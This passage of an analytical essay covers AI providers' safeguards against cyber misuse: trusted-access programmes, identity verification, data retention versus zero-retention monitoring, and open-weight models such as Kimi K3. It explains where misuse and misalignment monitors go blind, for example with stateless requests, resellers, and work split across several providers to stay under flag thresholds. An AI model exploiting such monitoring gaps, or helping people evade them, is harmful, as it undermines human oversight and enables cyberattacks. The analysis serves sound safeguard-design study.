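OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities and trusted users who exceed their approved scope. Such cases may be rare, but each could do more damage than an attack from an ordinary account. Someone with Blue access would have little need for a jailbreak, because Astra with that access scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws that OpenAI also uses to measure jailbreaks.

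To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 10,000 security professionals and 100 attackers apply for trusted access, and the checks admit 70% of the professionals and 2% of the attackers. Each applicant then asks for one proof-of-concept exploit. The model completes 92% of the requests from trusted users and 2.4% of those from everyone else, the same rates as Astra in OpenAI's tests.

| Exploits completed | Nobody has trusted access | With trusted access |
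|---|---|---|
| For professionals | 240 | about 6,500 |
| For attackers | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The professionals get 27 times as much help and the attackers 1.75 times as much. This could be a very good tradeoff if most of the professionals' work prevents attacks, or a bad one if a single extra exploit can cause a disaster. The two attackers who pass the checks get almost half of the help that goes to all 100. They would also be hard to detect afterwards, because writing exploits is normal among verified users.

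In this example, verification can also disadvantage legitimate professionals who fail the checks. About 1% of all applicants are attackers, but the share rises to 3.2% among those who fail, because most of the professionals have passed. A provider could therefore reasonably become more suspicious of unverified users, although 3,000 of the 3,098 are legitimate professionals.

Account security helps against outsiders who steal access, but not against a member who decides to misuse it. Organisations can reduce the second risk by giving Daybreak to only a few employees. OpenAI also forbids members to resell access, pass it on or build it into products for their customers.

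OpenAI made an exception to this last rule in June 2026, when it started a partner programme that lets approved security companies use a model with trusted access in products for their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. The programme could benefit organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but it also makes OpenAI rely more on the partners to notice when a customer tries to misuse the product.

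### Defenders who cannot get verified

Independent researchers face practical obstacles even when a programme is open to them. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi says they work as a certified bug-bounty hunter, someone companies pay to report software flaws, and that the identity check kept failing and restarting. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user says they lost access without explanation one day after receiving it, and a second user reports the same problem.

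OpenAI has acknowledged at least one error in its verification process. After correcting the technical issue, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. Those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of success. The forum posts may or may not concern the same fault. There are too few complaints to establish how often verification fails, but they show that trusted access, which is supposed to correct mistakes, can also introduce a new kind.

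Individuals also can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. An independent penetration tester can therefore get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra, while an equally skilled tester at an approved company can get fewer on both.

Applicants can also be turned down because of their location. OpenAI cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, whatever the applicant's skills or record. OpenAI also says it restricts access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. Country rules are easy to apply and may block some state-backed groups. But a hospital's security team in an excluded country needs to find flaws as much as one elsewhere, and determined attackers can disguise their location. Requiring identity documents makes that disguise harder to maintain, but it also excludes honest people whose documents the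 system can't verify.

### Tighter access for GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced a model that it trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model also learned to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should reduce the risk that it attacks a system outside an authorised test, but it helps less against a malicious member, who could describe an unauthorised system as part of the scope.

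*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model to a small number of approved customers because it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. An organisation needs approval for this particular model as well as Red approval, and by default its API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list. An API key is a string of characters that works for whoever holds it, so secure logins don't prevent someone from using a stolen key. The list should make a stolen key useless from an outsider's own network.

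Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain generally need an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, to use its strongest cyber model through the API. OpenAI therefore appears unwilling to offer this model without some safety check, even to customers with the strictest privacy terms.

These changes make it harder to misuse a trusted identity, but they also make the best tools less accessible to independent defenders. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access favours companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts. Those companies rely on open-source software, whose maintainers often lack such resources. O’Shei accepts that a head start for selected defenders is useful, but expects others to use automated flaw-finding tools on the maintainers’ code.

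The maintainers do get some of the benefit. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, is among the organisations using GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI had already demonstrated a system that found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel. A maintainer can also apply for Blue and use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. But a project that receives hundreds of reports from better-equipped outsiders still has to check and install the fixes before attackers get a model of similar strength.

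## What a provider cannot see

A classifier can classify only the text and activations it receives, so better classifiers would not close every gap in these safeguards. Providers delete some customers' text right after responding to it, know many users only through another company's product, and cannot see models that run on other people's hardware.

### Histories that nobody keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their text out of those logs. Real-time detectors still work on this traffic, since they need the text only while the model is processing it. But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety checks compatible with ZDR have so far assessed each interaction separately.

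OpenAI can still learn that a particular request looked dangerous, so it may be able to count an account's flags. It can't reread the text later or connect requests that each looked harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

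Other requests are hard to connect because they are stateless, meaning that the server keeps nothing that links one to the next. This is why OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which looks for agents acting against their users' intentions, can't always reconstruct what an agent did. It still checks stateless requests one by one and can alert the customer, but it can't pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI reports no such limit for its misuse monitor, which can block a single answer without access to what came before. Every API request comes from a customer's account, so the company can attribute it to that customer, but it may not know which of the account's thousands of requests belong to the same task.

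Anthropic decided that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for its strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, it has by default kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use Claude Fable 5, its successors or the Mythos models, which are versions with fewer safeguards for approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage and extortion campaigns among its reasons, along with jailbreak attempts that consist of hundreds of slightly different prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without knowing how that customer normally uses the models.

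A thirty-day retention period is still short for some of the misuse Anthropic worries about. The company assumes that a non-expert would need help with a weapon over weeks or months, so the earliest requests could be deleted before the later ones raise suspicion. An early flag can prevent this, because Anthropic may keep flagged text for longer.

### The privacy objection and the companies' answers

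Text that a provider keeps for safety monitoring can leak, and a court can demand it. Nearly all of it comes from people who have done nothing wrong, and some of it is about people who never used the model, such as a bank's clients or a hospital's patients.

Regulated companies object partly for legal reasons. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A provider that stores such text also becomes another data vendor, so the company has to notify its own customers and update contracts.

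Anthropic first responded by limiting access to the stored conversations, which its staff can't read by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic also says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Many regulated customers still found the 30-day rule hard to accept. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

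OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. On September 1, less than three months after its retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until the new system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal. For those customers, Anthropic had temporarily given up the ability to look across requests, which it considered essential, although its real-time classifiers still applied and it could withdraw the offer in response to misuse. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

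Both companies' new systems use software to compare related requests over time while the text stays in storage the customer controls. The systems differ mainly in who acts on a flag.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who follows up a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or a cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
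| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | The customer investigates, and OpenAI can act on the type and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, but only text that its classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI reserves the last arrangement for particular customers, when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and notifies them in writing beforehand.

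According to Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, the original disagreement was that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026, a Chinese trade report). Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

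Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer knows its staff and has a strong reason to stop the misuse. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. The approach also works badly if the customer's management is behind the misuse, though OpenAI also gets a copy of the alert, which offers some protection. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what the company would do if a customer ignored its flags.

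An alert without the relevant text also gives OpenAI little basis for recognising a false alarm. A customer who wants to appeal can share the text, but a law firm may not be free to do that and would then struggle to clear itself.

Neither new system covers consumers. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic was already storing consumer conversations before it introduced the 30-day rule. Large organisations can therefore get much stronger privacy than individuals. One reason for the difference is that a company is easier to identify and hold responsible, but a person who asks a chatbot about their own illness has as much interest in confidentiality as a hospital does.

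### Users behind another company's product

A provider cannot tell apart the users of an application built on its model unless the application sends an identifier for each user, which OpenAI leaves optional. OpenAI's terms make customers with zero data retention (ZDR) responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer is mainly for customers' internal business applications, which makes it less likely that both the user is unknown and the records are missing. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* also says that certain products built on Claude may extend ZDR to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, so the user may be two companies removed from Anthropic.

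Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Anthropic applies the same retention policy. With Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's platform, however, the stored text stays in the cloud company's environment, which could make it harder to compare what one actor does on several platforms.

These arrangements weaken account-level enforcement much more than they weaken the detectors. A probe scores the same activations whether a request comes from a person, an application or a reseller, and the system can block the answer in each case. But the provider does not know who made the request or what else that person has asked for.

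An honest application can pass on identifiers for its users and respond to complaints about them, but an unauthorised reseller has no reason to do either. The provider has to rely on other traces, such as the unusual registration and login details in the reseller case that Anthropic described. Banning the reseller's account doesn't identify its customers, who may find another reseller.

### Work spread over several companies

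When someone divides harmful work among several companies' models, each company sees only its own part. The research platform that Anthropic discovered in 2026 was being set up to send requests to another company's model whenever Claude refused them. That company would have received the requests without the history that made Anthropic suspicious.

In the earlier invented example, a provider that acted after five flags had a better than 99% chance of catching an attacker with 20 harmful conversations, each flagged with a probability of 50%. If four companies see five of those conversations each, a company has to flag every one of them to reach five, and the chance that at least one company does so is

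1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^4 ≈ 12%

The detectors are just as accurate as before. The four companies could get back above 99% by adding up their flags, without exchanging any text, provided they could tell that the accounts belonged to the same person.

The Frontier Model Forum lists information-sharing and early-warning systems among the ways developers can help others defend against AI-enabled threats. Its members have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Outsiders have little evidence of how often the companies use it, or whether they warn one another about individual accounts. The agreement doesn't bind developers outside the Forum, so a person every member has banned may still find a capable model elsewhere.

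Providers can share misuse techniques more easily than the identities of suspected users, because a description of a new jailbreak needn't identify anyone. Every developer can read the case reports that Anthropic and Google publish, though often only after the companies have disrupted the operation. A shared list of flagged accounts might stop more misuse, but it would also spread each company's mistakes. If one provider wrongly flagged a virologist, others might restrict them without seeing the evidence. The new privacy systems also make sharing harder, because a provider that holds only the type and severity of an alert has little to pass on.

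### Models that anyone can run

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software around it and can leave out the detectors. Safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public mainly from misuse of capabilities that open models lack.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test advanced AI, jointly assessed Kimi K3. They published their first results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In the tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

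K3 was much less capable than the leading American models, which the two bodies tested with system-level safeguards switched off. The most serious result on ExploitBench is running code of the attacker's choice. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, the strongest models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, reached 11.

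K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Most real networks would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and was built with a path to the goal.

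The assessment doesn't cover biology. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz relied partly on other users' reports and saw no explicit safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz was concerned that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risk, and thought it would be foolish to depend on safeguards that anyone could remove once the weights were public.

Researchers have nonetheless built probes that hosts of open-weight models could use. Goodfire has made cyber monitors for Kimi K3, and Alfano and colleagues integrated Iris into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. But a model doesn't need a probe to write an answer, so a host that leaves it out gets the same text slightly faster. Publishing a probe therefore helps only with hosts that want to detect misuse.

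Hosting companies that choose to monitor could still cover much of the use of open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of its users probably depend on a hosting company. That company can observe activations, text and accounts much as the provider of a closed model can, and a law or contract could require it to monitor them. Groups with enough money and skill to run the model themselves would avoid this monitoring, and they may include some of the most dangerous ones.

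A developer can also build protection into the model's weights, for example by filtering detailed descriptions of attack methods out of the training data. Every copy of the model then includes the protection, and a host can't simply leave it out as it could a probe.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on filtering training data alone. A model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous ability, and a user can supply the missing material later, in a prompt or through further training. Filtering may be especially hard in cybersecurity because, as Mowshowitz points out, attacking software and writing it require largely the same skill. A developer that wants its model to program well may therefore be able to remove only a small part of the model's ability to attack software.
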